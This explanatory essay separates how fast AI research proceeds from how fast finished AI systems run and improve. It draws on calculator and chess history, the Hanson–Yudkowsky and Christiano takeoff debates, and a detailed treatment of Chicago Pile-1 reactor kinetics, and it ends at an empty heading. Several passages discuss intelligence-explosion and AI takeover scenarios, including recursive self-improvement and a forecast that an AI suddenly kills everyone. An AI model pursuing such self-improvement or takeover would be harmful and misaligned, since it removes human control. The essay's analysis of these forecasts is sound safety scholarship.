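# The speed of AI research and the speed of the AI it builds: how they differ and why they are confused

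## Two speeds: how long an AI takes to develop and how fast it runs

Research speed is how long people take to find and build a working artificial intelligence (AI) method. Operating speed is how fast the finished system computes, answers or completes a task. Researchers may spend decades on a method that runs in milliseconds, but arguments about the future of AI sometimes treat evidence about one speed as evidence about the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, objected to this in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), where he compared AI research with physics research and a working AI with a nuclear reaction.

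### The case of the calculator

Dorr E. Felt patented the Comptometer, a mechanical calculator, in 1887. The first commercial all-electronic desktop calculator, the ANITA, followed 74 years later, in 1961, from a British firm that the Computer History Museum's *Electronic Calculators* links to Felt. Norbert Kitz designed it around vacuum tubes, and the design took four years. The Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Desk and pocket calculators* lists 144 tubes and a price of 4,200 German marks, as much as a Volkswagen Beetle, for a machine that could add, subtract, multiply and divide. The design also relied on half a century of electronics and on the centuries of mathematics that turned multiplication into a routine a circuit can follow.

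A person using a calculator doesn't wait for any of that. In *The 'Powerful Pocketful'*, Whitney, Rodé and Tung (1972) described the HP-35, a new pocket calculator from Hewlett-Packard, and compared its speed with that of the slide rule, the sliding scale engineers then used for such calculations. Engineers who knew both instruments well worked three problems, including the great-circle distance between San Francisco and Miami. Two of the problems took 65 seconds on the calculator and five minutes on the slide rule, and the third took 20 seconds against three minutes and 15 seconds. The comparison appeared in the manufacturer's own journal, and Whitney and colleagues warned that the times were not typical, so the ratio is rough. It probably understates the calculator's speed, because the HP-35 carried out each operation as soon as the user pressed its key, and most of the 65 seconds therefore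 went on pressing keys.

Neither the 74 years nor the four implies that the ANITA multiplied slowly. Quick development doesn't imply a fast program either, since a programmer can spend an afternoon writing a search that takes a month to run.

How quickly calculators improved from one model to the next is a separate quantity. A 1961 desktop machine had four functions, and by 1972 a nine-ounce pocket model had logarithms and trigonometry. According to the Computer History Museum's *From Desktops to Handhelds*, the first mass-market handheld cost $245 in 1971, and similar calculators sold for $10 within a decade. No one could have predicted these improvements from how long Kitz's design work took or how long a machine took to do one multiplication.

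### What "fast" can mean

For AI, this last quantity is improvement speed, or how fast the abilities of successive AI systems rise over calendar time. Research speed is how quickly a field reaches a working method. The two are easy to confuse because both concern the work of laboratories and both are measured in years. But a field could have slow research and fast improvement if it failed for twenty years, found a method that worked, and then doubled its results every year.

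A rise in ability is also different from a rise in operating speed. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist quoted in Yudkowsky's chapter, doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. Conversely, a laboratory may release a system that is more able than its predecessor but slower to answer, because it computes for longer before it replies.

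Engineers measure several kinds of operating speed separately. Serial speed is how many steps a system can do per second when each step depends on the one before. Throughput is the total work the system does per second, including everything it does in parallel. Latency is the delay between an input and the result. An office with one writer who produces ten pages an hour has the same throughput as an office with ten writers who each produce one page an hour, but the first office can finish a single page in six minutes, while the second needs an hour.

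| | One writer at ten pages an hour | Ten writers at one page an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| Serial speed (pages that build on one another) | 10 an hour | 1 an hour |
| Throughput | 10 pages an hour | 10 pages an hour |
| Latency for a single page | 6 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Time for ten unrelated one-page letters | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Time for a ten-page story, each page following from the last | 1 hour | 10 hours |

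The two offices produce the same number of pages a day, so they are equally fast at writing unrelated letters. The second office is slower at writing the story, because nobody there can start page seven until a colleague has finished page six, and hiring another ninety writers would not help. Latency can also change while the other two measures stay the same. If the single writer lives in another town and the post takes a day each way, a customer waits two days and six minutes for one page, though the writer still produces ten an hour.

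Forecasts about AI often include figures for both throughput and serial speed. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* forecasts perhaps 100 million human-equivalents of AI running at once, and soon afterwards running at ten or more times human speed. Both figures are one forecaster's guesses. The 100 million is a measure of throughput. If every copy worked at a human pace, a chain of reasoning that takes a person a year would still take a year, however many copies there were. A tenfold increase in serial speed would cut that year to about five weeks. Multiplying the two figures into a single "billion-fold" speed-up would therefore badly misread the forecast.

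### The passage of 2008

The draft of Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* is dated 31 August 2006, before the book that includes it was published. Yudkowsky was then working at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His argument appears in section 7 of the draft, "Rates of intelligence increase", which became section 15.8 of the book.

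The "intelligence explosion", a term from the British mathematician I. J. Good, is a claim about how quickly AI improves. According to Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Good proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. They would then spot further opportunities for improvement and quickly leave human intelligence far behind. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill say more cautiously in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that once AI systems can design and build more capable AI systems, progress might accelerate and lead to a rapid increase in capabilities.

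Yudkowsky wrote that he often met scepticism about this scenario from people who cited AI's reputation for very slow progress. He named none of them, so it is hard to tell whether he was answering a strong version of the objection. He did take the reputation seriously, and he opened the chapter with it. He remarked there that building a star out of hydrogen is also difficult, but nobody holds this against astronomers because they never promised to build one. In his view, the field had embarrassed itself less because AI is hard than because people so readily believe that they understand it.

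His reply to the sceptics begins with the story of the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built at the University of Chicago in 1942. He then argued that confusing the speed of AI research with the speed of a real AI "mixes up the map with the territory" and is like confusing the speed of physics research with the speed of nuclear reactions.

In that figure of speech, the territory is the world and the map is somebody's knowledge of it. Slow progress in AI means that people are slow to learn how to build a certain kind of machine, so it belongs with the drawing of the map. How fast the machine computes once it exists is a fact about the machine. An earlier footnote in Yudkowsky's chapter describes the general error of mistaking a state of one's own knowledge for a property of the object, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes named the mind projection fallacy. Someone who calls a phenomenon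 mysterious may come to think that mystery is a feature of the phenomenon rather than of their own ignorance. Likewise, a machine that people are slow to understand may still run fast.

The passage contains three comparisons, each with a different purpose. Nearly all of it is about the one with nuclear interactions. A small group of physicists needed years to build the reactor, but once it ran, things happened "on the timescale of nuclear interactions, not the timescale of human discourse".

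Yudkowsky claims that elementary nuclear events happen much faster than neurons fire. A neuron is a nerve cell that gathers signals from other cells and, when these are strong enough, sends an electrical pulse along a fibre to the cells beyond it. Its firing rate is the number of pulses it sends per second. Neurons are the yardstick here because physicists and AI researchers think by means of these pulses.

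Then he added, "Much the same may be said of transistors." A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. A modern processor contains billions of them, and they switch in step with a timing signal whose cycles per second are the processor's clock rate. The comparison is applied to computers only in that one sentence. Taken strictly, the sentence is about elementary steps, and it means that a transistor switches faster than a neuron fires. The passage gives no figure for how many of these steps a finished answer takes.

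The AI systems that most people now encounter are language models, which Yudkowsky could not have had in mind in 2006. A language model reads a text and computes which token, often a word or part of one, is likely to come next. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Development speed and operating speed differ here much as they do for the calculator. Researchers took decades to invent the method, and training a particular model, which means adjusting its billions of internal numbers on large amounts of text, can take months. All of that counts as research time. Operating speed is how fast the finished model produces tokens, each of which takes a small fraction of a second.

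Yudkowsky drew another lesson from the reactor, about how many new improvements each self-improvement sets off on average. This lesson concerns the speed of improvement, and his case for an intelligence explosion depends on it more than on the remark about maps, which only removes a reason for doubt. He also concluded that work on "Friendly AI", his term for AI that does not want to harm people, could not wait until AI existed, because the work would take years and had to be finished before the AI was. People often told him that nobody needed to worry about Friendly AI because AI did not yet exist, and he thought this was badly wrong.

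### Timelines and takeoffs

In the later literature, a timeline is a forecast of the date by which some level of AI will exist, and a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A forecaster can have a longer timeline than someone else and still expect a faster takeoff. For example, one person may expect human-level AI in 2035 and AI far beyond it fifteen years later, while another expects human-level AI only in 2070 but AI far beyond it within a few months.

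Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They define AGI mainly as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They use "timelines" for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and treat takeoff, the speed at which capabilities improve, as a separate point of disagreement. Their figures also show how much a timeline depends on which event is being forecast. In the large expert survey they cite, the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two events that might both casually be called "the arrival of AI". The 2047 estimate was thirteen years earlier than the median in a survey conducted one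 year before.

Research speed directly affects when advanced AI arrives. If a field solves its problems slowly, AI arrives later, so a sceptic who points to decades of slow progress has at least some evidence about timelines. The length of a takeoff depends on how fast AI improves after it arrives, and operating speed may affect that if the AI systems do some of the improving.

The passage on the two speeds comes from a section of Yudkowsky's chapter about takeoff. He gave no date for AI there, and warned only that people should not count on being warned far in advance. He declined to give narrow confidence intervals for the size of the jump that might follow, and said that he tended to assume arbitrarily large jumps. He did so because the assumption was conservative, because it discouraged people from building AI without really understanding it, and because he thought large jumps were probable.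 Only the third reason is a forecast. The first two are reasons for caution, and would hold even if he thought a slow takeoff somewhat more likely than a fast one.

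## What the argument proves, and why people confuse the speeds

Yudkowsky made his remark about the map and the territory in a few sentences and did not spell out the reasoning behind it. In steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. How long research takes depends on people, ideas, experiments, money and the computing power that researchers can get.
2. How fast a finished system runs depends on its hardware and on how many serial steps its method needs.
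3. These causes are distinct.
4. A long period of research is therefore no evidence that the resulting system will be slow.

Most of what slows research has no effect on the finished machine's speed. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, for instance, attributes much of the wait for significant ideas to a shortage of great thinkers on the nature of intelligence, and adds that many of the insights have to come one after another. If so, a field might spend decades on a handful of insights, and hiring more people would only partly shorten the wait. But the finished program, like the calculator, would not have to wait for those insights again.

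In the simplest case, the time a system needs for one answer is the number of serial steps multiplied by the time per step. A method with a million serial steps, at a microsecond each, takes one second. If the hardware can't do all the parallel work at once, the total work divided by the throughput sets a second limit, and the answer takes at least as long as the larger of the two.

A method can also be fully specified but far too slow to run in practice. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, gives the example of Marcus Hutter's AIXI(tl) in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014). AIXI(tl) is a design for a theoretically optimal general intelligence, but Tomasik says most AI researchers think it won't lead to a real one because it would require an astronomical amount of computation.

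### When scarce computing causes both delays

The conclusion in step 4 doesn't follow just because the two lists of causes differ. Both lists include computing power, and if a shared cause is important, it can slow both research and operation. Slowness in one is then evidence of slowness in the other.

Suppose a method needs 10^15 operations for each answer, and nobody will wait longer than 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The method becomes usable only when affordable hardware reaches 10^12 operations a second. Researchers who had the idea earlier must wait until then, and when their system first works, it takes the full 17 minutes to produce an answer. If affordable computing doubles every two years, the same answer takes about half a minute after ten years and about one second after twenty.

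In this example, a sceptic who expected a slow system after long research would be right, at least for a few years. But the length of the delay is a poor guide to how slow the system is. A method that needed ten times as many operations would become usable six or seven years later, and it would also take 17 minutes at first. Whenever computing is the bottleneck, the first working system takes about as long to run as its users will tolerate.

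If the missing piece is an idea, a long delay would be a reason to expect a fast first system. Hardware keeps improving while the researchers are stuck, so when somebody has the idea, the first system may run on machines far faster than it needs.

Tomasik thinks computing limits slow progress in AI as well as the finished system. He argues that even a theoretically optimal algorithm needs a lot of hardware or some approximations, and probably both, to work in the real world. He quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thinks AI would be trivial if nobody had to economise on time and memory. If Goertzel is right, much of AI research consists of making methods fast enough to use, so researchers work on the "distinct" causes of step 3 together.

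Step 4 therefore needs a qualification. A long research period is evidence of a slow system only if a shortage of computing power caused the delay, and even then only for the first versions.

### Chess in 1997

Chess closely fits the invented example. By about 1950, programmers knew that a computer could play by listing its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on, then picking the move that leads to the best outcome. With unlimited time and memory, such a program would play perfectly. But no computer beat the world champion in a match until May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Each side had two hours for its first forty moves, an average of three minutes a move.

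Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play that well in the time allowed. In the discussion under his post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), the AI researcher Ege Erdil says that chess programs on ordinary hardware were still rated only 2,400 to 2,500 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. Kasparov was rated about 2,800, so a program of that strength would score on average between 0.9 and 1.5 points in ten games against him.

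Erdil argued that the same programs could have played at the level of the top humans with orders of magnitude more time to think. If a home computer searched a hundred times more slowly than Deep Blue, for example, it would have needed five hours for each move that took Deep Blue three minutes. Erdil thought that with enough time, the home programs would "obviously" have been stronger than Deep Blue.

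One commenter didn't find this obvious. A home computer of the time might have had 16 megabytes of memory, and extra hours help little once the memory is full. The commenter also pointed to correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. The extra time used to help humans more than machines, because humans examine fewer lines of play but choose them much better. For a program that examines nearly every line, the work grows exponentially with each move it looks ahead. If each further move multiplies the work by six, a program with a hundred times as much time can look only two or three moves further.

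Another participant replied that Erdil had given the extra time only to the machine, and Erdil added that a human slowed down by a factor of ten would also lose when given equal time and catch up when given more. This answers the point about correspondence chess but not the one about memory. It remains unclear whether the home computer of 1997 had a champion's ability and lacked only the speed, or was just a weaker player.

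Chess programs no longer need a supercomputer. A free program on an ordinary phone, given a second or two per move, now plays better than any human champion. Almost half a century passed between the basic method and Deep Blue's victory, and nobody could have inferred from that delay how fast a chess program would be a few decades later.

### Is every mastered task a fast one?

Erdil had brought up chess to answer a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's. A commenter had written that whenever people had got AI to do a task at all, the AI did it "far far faster than humans". The examples were arithmetic and AI-generated text and art. If this is right, the four steps are unnecessary, because any AI that works will be fast however long the research took.

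Erdil first objected that "far far faster" lumps together very different margins. He estimated that a computer multiplies 32-bit integers at least ten billion times faster than a person, but that a language model of the time wrote only about twenty times faster than a quick typist.

He then called the claim a tautology. In practice, people don't say that AI can do a task until it beats the top humans at it within a reasonable time. When programs for the board game Go played like good amateurs, nobody announced that AI had mastered Go, but people could equally well have announced that it played at a superhuman level very slowly.

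Erdil is right about how people count successes, but his reply answers only part of the claim. If people count only systems that win in normal playing time, every system they count will be at least roughly as fast as a human. That rule doesn't explain why chess programs became far faster. Erdil offered a version of the claim that isn't a tautology, in which the computing an AI needs to compete with top humans falls steeply, so the AI goes quickly from much slower than people to much faster. He saw some truth in this, though he didn't think serial speed was the reason.

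Another commenter looked for a version that was neither trivially true nor trivially false, and asked whether there is any task that machines once did well but slowly, and still do slowly after two decades of further work. The commenter thought not, but for the mundane reason that, until fairly recently, computers improved so much in twenty years that old programs became enormously faster without being changed. That reason is weaker for a system that reaches human level today if hardware no longer improves at the old rate.

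The comparison also depends on how hard the task is. A participant pointed out that future AIs might use long searches to improve their answers, which would make them slower than people at sufficiently difficult tasks but still faster at easy ones. Erdil made the related point that serial speed tends to fall as developers build systems for broader and more complex tasks. He added that anyone who concludes from the output speed of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 that it thinks faster than a human should also conclude that a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4.

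The exchange supports a weaker claim than the original one. Machines that reach human level at a task have usually not stayed slow for long, but the first ones may be slow, and later ones may be too if their developers use the extra computing power to produce better answers.

### Why improvement speed is a different matter

The argument covers only operating speed, so someone could accept all of it and still expect AI to improve slowly. The people, ideas, experiments, money and computing that determine how long a field takes to reach its first working method also determine how quickly it improves that method. The claim of distinct causes is therefore false for research speed and improvement speed. Fifty years of slow progress are some reason to expect slow progress in the next year, unless something about those causes changes.

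AI that does research could change them, but a fast AI will improve AI quickly only if three conditions hold. It must be capable of the research. The research must be held up by a shortage of thinking, since faster thought does little for a laboratory that is waiting for experiments or chips. And improvements must not become harder to find more quickly than the AI becomes better at finding them. A researcher who works ten times faster on problems that need ten times as much work progresses at the same rate as before. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls this relation between effort and gain "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and treats it as the key issue.

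Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists three possible outcomes once AI helps to build better AI: the intelligence of successive systems might explode, progress might speed up by some multiple, or the gains might quickly fizzle out. Machines could be very fast in all three cases. A commenter on *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* warned that even if self-improvement never led to an explosion, huge numbers of processors working millions of times faster than brains could still make AI pervasive and powerful.

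### Past pace as evidence of future pace

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the best-known case for judging future progress by past progress. He and Yudkowsky debated this on a blog in 2008, and their posts became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a sudden rise of one AI far above everything else.

Hanson began with tools that help people improve other tools. Sometimes a group of tools is so useful for improving one another that they all advance very quickly together. He wrote that such "storms" usually run out soon, and that no more than three in human history had an impact large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy. He then imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to improve its tools in private until it can take over most industries, and asked what would convince an investor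 that it had even a tiny chance.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that nobody had come closer to the UberTool plan, and that Engelbart understood what such tools would look like long before others did. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson argued that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small insights usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AI minds would be an exception.

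Yudkowsky did not dispute that such storms are rare, but he thought the invention of farming set too low a standard for AI and that animal and human brains were better precedents. He also thought that "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work, explained why human brains took over and Engelbart failed. Engelbart's team could improve its software, but its members still thought with the same brains. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AIs should gain more from earlier successes than teams of humans with tools do.

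History contains only three large accelerations. That is enough to show that a new project is very unlikely to cause the next one, and Hanson's argument is strong against any project about which people know nothing else. But three cases are too few to show what happens when researchers become faster or more numerous with each round of work, as Yudkowsky expected of AI.

Forecasts also differ depending on which past quantity people extrapolate. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu discuss the share of the economy that AI has automated, a trend they associate with Hanson. The share is very small, so a straight extrapolation would put full automation centuries away. They reject that result and propose instead to count the core abilities that AI systems have gained over the past ten or fifteen years and those they still lack.

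Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used the past differently. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that technology usually improves continuously, so before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3% he took as the starting point. So Christiano expected progress to be far faster than in the past, and inferred from the past only that there would be intermediate steps.

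An obvious counterexample is the human brain, which differs little from a chimpanzee's but has had vastly greater effects. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas people who build AI will aim for usefulness the whole time. He also put a limit on how strongly the jump from chimpanzees to humans counts against gradual progress. Suppose that someone who believes in gradual progress gives his explanation a 25% chance before looking at the evidence, and that the explanation, if true, would make the jump unsurprising. The jump then had at least about a 25% chance on the gradual view and at most a 100% chance on the rival view, so it can multiply the odds in favour of the rival view by no more than about four.

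Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in September 2021 (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepted that every breakthrough has precursors, but denied that the precursors have a proportionate share of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but the prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, contained little that was technically new and still broke the trend in Go performance.

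He also called Christiano's treatment of the chimpanzees an argument from ignorance, because Christiano noted that circumstances had been different for evolution and then returned to assuming smooth progress by default, without a model of how effort turns into ability. He insisted that human history has no case of recursive self-improvement, because people can't read their own source code, copy themselves or experiment on the copies.

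Yudkowsky's examples refute the idea that a nearly finished technology must have nearly the full effect. He selected them, though, so they don't show how often a technology's effect jumps. His forecast is hard to test with economic data, since he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. Christiano's forecast at least includes a sign that people could look for in advance. But historical evidence can't answer Yudkowsky's objection about self-improvement, and Christiano also needs the premise that AIs doing research will resemble human researchers in the relevant ways.

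This dispute is not about the difference between a description and the thing it describes. Hanson and Christiano could agree that a finished AI will think very quickly without changing their arguments.

### Where the confusion comes from, and who is guilty of it

People confuse the two speeds partly because of the vocabulary. One heading in Christiano's essay reads "Slower takeoff means faster progress". He meant that if AI develops gradually, weaker systems will have large effects before the strongest ones exist, so AI changes the world sooner. Yudkowsky thought the phrasing was disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect those large effects later. Christiano was measuring how long before superintelligence the effects would come, while Yudkowsky was measuring how long after 2021.

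"Fast" can also refer to very different lengths of time. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky explaining that by a fast increase in capability he means one that takes weeks or hours rather than years or decades. An hour is a very long time for a processor that completes a cycle in a nanosecond. In the forecast *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI progress speeds up to 2 times and eventually 100 times its normal rate. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* points out that this number includes the time to run experiments. It describes the speed of research, but a reader could easily mistake it for a claim that the AI thinks 100 times faster than a person.

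People also read timelines as takeoff forecasts, and may take a distant date for AGI to mean that change will be gradual. Erdil and Besiroglu put AGI thirty years away, but the AI they have in mind might make the economy grow ten times faster.

Yudkowsky attacked the inference from slow research to a slow machine, but clear cases of it are hard to find in print. Tomasik comes close, since he argues that takeoff will be gradual because science is always a gradual process and almost all innovations in AI have moved in tiny steps. But his conclusion is about how fast AI will improve. In the same essay he expects a point at which humans can't keep up with the pace of AI thinking, and remarks that automated stock trading has already reached it. Hanson and Christiano don't make the inference either. Perhaps the unnamed sceptics whom Yudkowsky met made it only in conversation, or perhaps they were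 making Hanson's argument about improvement and he mistook it for this weaker one.

Some people make the reverse inference, from fast AI to fast research, though they add further premises. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse observe that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI grows more than 500 times faster. Once AI's cognitive labour rivals human research effort, they argue, the total will grow far more quickly and drive faster technological progress. Their figures concern the quantity of thinking, which is closer to throughput than to serial speed, and their conclusion assumes that more thinking is what technological progress requires. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* questions that assumption. It argues that people have thought hard about how good AIs might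 be, but not about how hard it will be to develop particular technologies.

Yudkowsky doesn't treat fast thought as sufficient for fast progress. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares discuss a civilisation of brilliant minds running at 10,000 times human speed. They say such minds would notice that their main bottleneck was waiting for experimental results, and would try to reduce the wait. How far they could reduce it is an open question, and knowing that their processors are fast isn't enough to settle it. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky described a bottleneck outside the laboratory. He said that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so he saw little use in an AI that could do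 the design in an hour.

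## The comparison with nuclear reactions

The idea of a nuclear chain reaction came nine years before the first machine that sustained one. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". According to Yudkowsky's chapter, physicists then needed hours or weeks of work to split a handful of nuclei. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a way around this difficulty the same year, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy*. His idea relied on neutrons, the uncharged particles found in atomic nuclei. If one neutron could split a nucleus and release two or more others, these could split more nuclei, and the process would keep itself going.

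Szilard didn't know which element would behave like this. In Berlin in 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them, and physicists named the process fission. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a court under the stands of the University of Chicago's sports ground.

### The run of Chicago Pile-1

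The pile was a 20-foot stack of graphite blocks, many of which held lumps of uranium. Graphite slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium. According to UChicago News' *first nuclear reactor explained*, crews worked round the clock for two weeks and finished the 57 layers on the evening of 1 December. Fermi had calculated that between layers 56 and 57 the pile would become large enough to sustain a chain reaction. Only the control rods, wooden strips covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium, kept the reaction from starting that night.

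The next morning the team withdrew all but one of the rods and began to pull the last one out in stages. Each time, the neutron count rose and then levelled off, as Fermi had predicted. At 11:30 an automatic safety rod crashed into the pile and shut it down, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. According to Trapnell (1946), who based his account on the recollections of people who were there, George Weil pulled out the rod at 3:25 in the afternoon. Fermi told the others that this time the trace would keep climbing. Norman Hilberry, who later recalled feeling silly, stood by with an axe, ready to cut the rope that held an emergency rod.

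The clicks of the neutron counter merged into a roar, the team switched to a chart recorder, and Fermi raised his hand to announce that the reactor had gone critical. Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) gives its power as about half a watt, roughly 1/200 of the heat a resting person gives off.

### How quickly a chain reaction grows

The important number for a pile is k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is 1.0006, then 10,000 fissions cause 10,006 more, these cause about 10,012, and so on. After n such generations, an initial number N₀ has become

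N = N₀ × kⁿ

If a generation takes l seconds, there are t/l generations in t seconds, so N = N₀ × k^(t/l). This is the same as N₀ × e^(t × ln k / l), where e is about 2.718. For k very close to 1, ln k is almost equal to k − 1, which gives

N = N₀ × e^(t/T), with T = l / (k − 1)

T is the reactor's period, which DOE's *Reactor Kinetics Summary* (1993) defines as the time power takes to change by a factor of e. The doubling time is 0.693 times the period.

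Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of the bomb project, gives k as about 1.0006 for the pile with all its neutron absorbers removed. Lecture slides from nuceng.ca (2004) give a generation time of about 0.001 seconds for a reactor that uses heavy water to slow its neutrons, and 0.0003 seconds for a common type that uses ordinary water. For graphite, 0.001 seconds is also a reasonable round figure. The period would then be 0.001 / 0.0006, or 1.7 seconds, and the pile's output would double every 1.2 seconds.

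But the reaction took about two minutes to double, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The calculation is wrong by a factor of a hundred because it assumes that all neutrons leave the nucleus at once.

### The neutrons that arrive late

Nearly all the neutrons from fission leave the nucleus almost immediately. An early Los Alamos report, *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, calls these neutrons "prompt" and presumes that they leave within about a trillionth of a second. A prompt generation lasts a thousandth of a second, so the neutron spends most of that time slowing down and drifting through the pile until another nucleus absorbs it.

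A few neutrons come later, because some fragments of a split nucleus are unstable and release a neutron only after a radioactive decay. The American training handbook reproduced in Nuclear Power Training's *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons* sorts these fragments into six groups, with half-lives from 0.23 to 55.7 seconds. For uranium-235, the kind of uranium that does most of the splitting in such a pile, delayed neutrons make up 0.65% of the total.

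Such a small share might seem negligible, but the delays are thousands of times longer than a prompt generation. Nuclear Power Training's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* uses an average of 12.5 seconds for a delayed generation. With a prompt generation of a thousandth of a second, the overall average is

0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 12.5 = 0.082 seconds

In the handbook's example, prompt neutrons are twenty times faster than this, and the average generation time is 0.0813 seconds. Making 99.35% of the neutrons twenty times faster therefore shortens the average generation time by only about 1%.

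With this average, the period at k = 1.0006 is 137 seconds and the doubling time is 95 seconds. Using a single average is a simplification, and treating the six groups separately gives a doubling time of about 76 seconds. But Smyth's value of k applies to the pile with every absorber removed, so k was lower if part of the last rod was still inside during the run. At k = 1.0004, the doubling time would be about two minutes.

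Accounts differ on how long the growth lasted. Yudkowsky and Soares say the output doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000 times over fourteen doublings. Physics Today says the pile ran critical for only four and a half minutes, enough for about two doublings. The 28 minutes match the interval between 3:25, when Weil pulled the rod, and 3:53, when Argonne National Laboratory says the reaction became self-sustaining. Perhaps the pile spent much of that interval approaching criticality. The disagreement affects the total rise but not the doubling time.

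### When prompt neutrons are enough

At k = 1.0006, 10,000 fissions cause 10,006 more. Prompt neutrons cause 9,941 of these, and delayed neutrons cause the other 65. Without the delayed neutrons, each generation would be about 0.6% smaller than the one before, and the reaction would die out. The reaction in the pile could therefore grow only as the delayed neutrons arrived.

This changes when k reaches about 1.0065, where k × 0.9935 equals 1. Physicists call this point prompt criticality. Beyond it, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, and the late ones no longer limit how fast it grows. If k in a graphite pile rose to 1.02, the prompt neutrons alone would multiply by 1.0134 in each generation, and output would double in about a twentieth of a second. An increase of less than 2% in k would shorten the doubling time well over a thousandfold.

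According to the Nuclear Museum, Chicago Pile-1 later ran at up to 200 watts. Going from half a watt to 200 takes between eight and nine doublings, or about 17 minutes at two minutes each. If all its neutrons had been prompt, the same pile at the same k would have taken ten seconds. At a k of 1.02, it would have taken less than half a second, too little time for Hilberry to use his axe.

A graphite pile would still not explode like an atomic bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a reactor 0.65% past criticality "explodes", and such a reactor could wreck itself and its surroundings. But each generation of neutrons in the reactor still takes about a thousandth of a second. A bomb has no graphite to slow the neutrons, so they cross its small lump of metal very fast. In his notes *nuclear reactions*, Denker, who warns that he is not an expert, gives a figure of a few nanoseconds per generation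 for a weapon.

A laboratory experiment supports a figure of about that size. Mihalczo (1963) brought a cylinder of uranium alloy, with nothing to slow its neutrons, very slightly past prompt criticality. He reported an excess of up to 11 cents, where a cent is a hundredth of the gap between criticality and prompt criticality. At 11 cents, each prompt generation was about 0.07% larger than the last, close to the 0.06% growth per generation in Fermi's pile. The shortest period was 16 millionths of a second, which implies a generation time of about eleven nanoseconds. Power peaked at 100,000 megawatts in a burst that heated the metal by as much as 400°C.

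| | Growth per generation | Generation time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Pile-1, if all neutrons were prompt | 0.06% | 0.001 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Chicago Pile-1, with delayed neutrons averaged in | 0.06% | 0.082 seconds | 95 seconds |
| Mihalczo's uranium alloy | 0.07% | about 11 nanoseconds | about 11 microseconds |
| A bomb in which each fission causes two more | 100% | about 10 nanoseconds | about 10 nanoseconds |

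In the bomb, eighty doublings from a single fission would split about a kilogram of uranium, and they would take less than a microsecond.

People have controlled prompt-critical reactions, but not by moving rods and watching a trace. The history blog Nuclear Secrecy describes a wartime experiment by the physicist Otto Frisch, the "dragon", in which a piece of uranium fell through a nearly critical assembly. For the instant it passed through, prompt neutrons alone could sustain the reaction, and the fuel heated by 2°C per millisecond. Frisch relied on gravity to end each burst because no operator could have reacted in time.

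### Which part of the comparison holds

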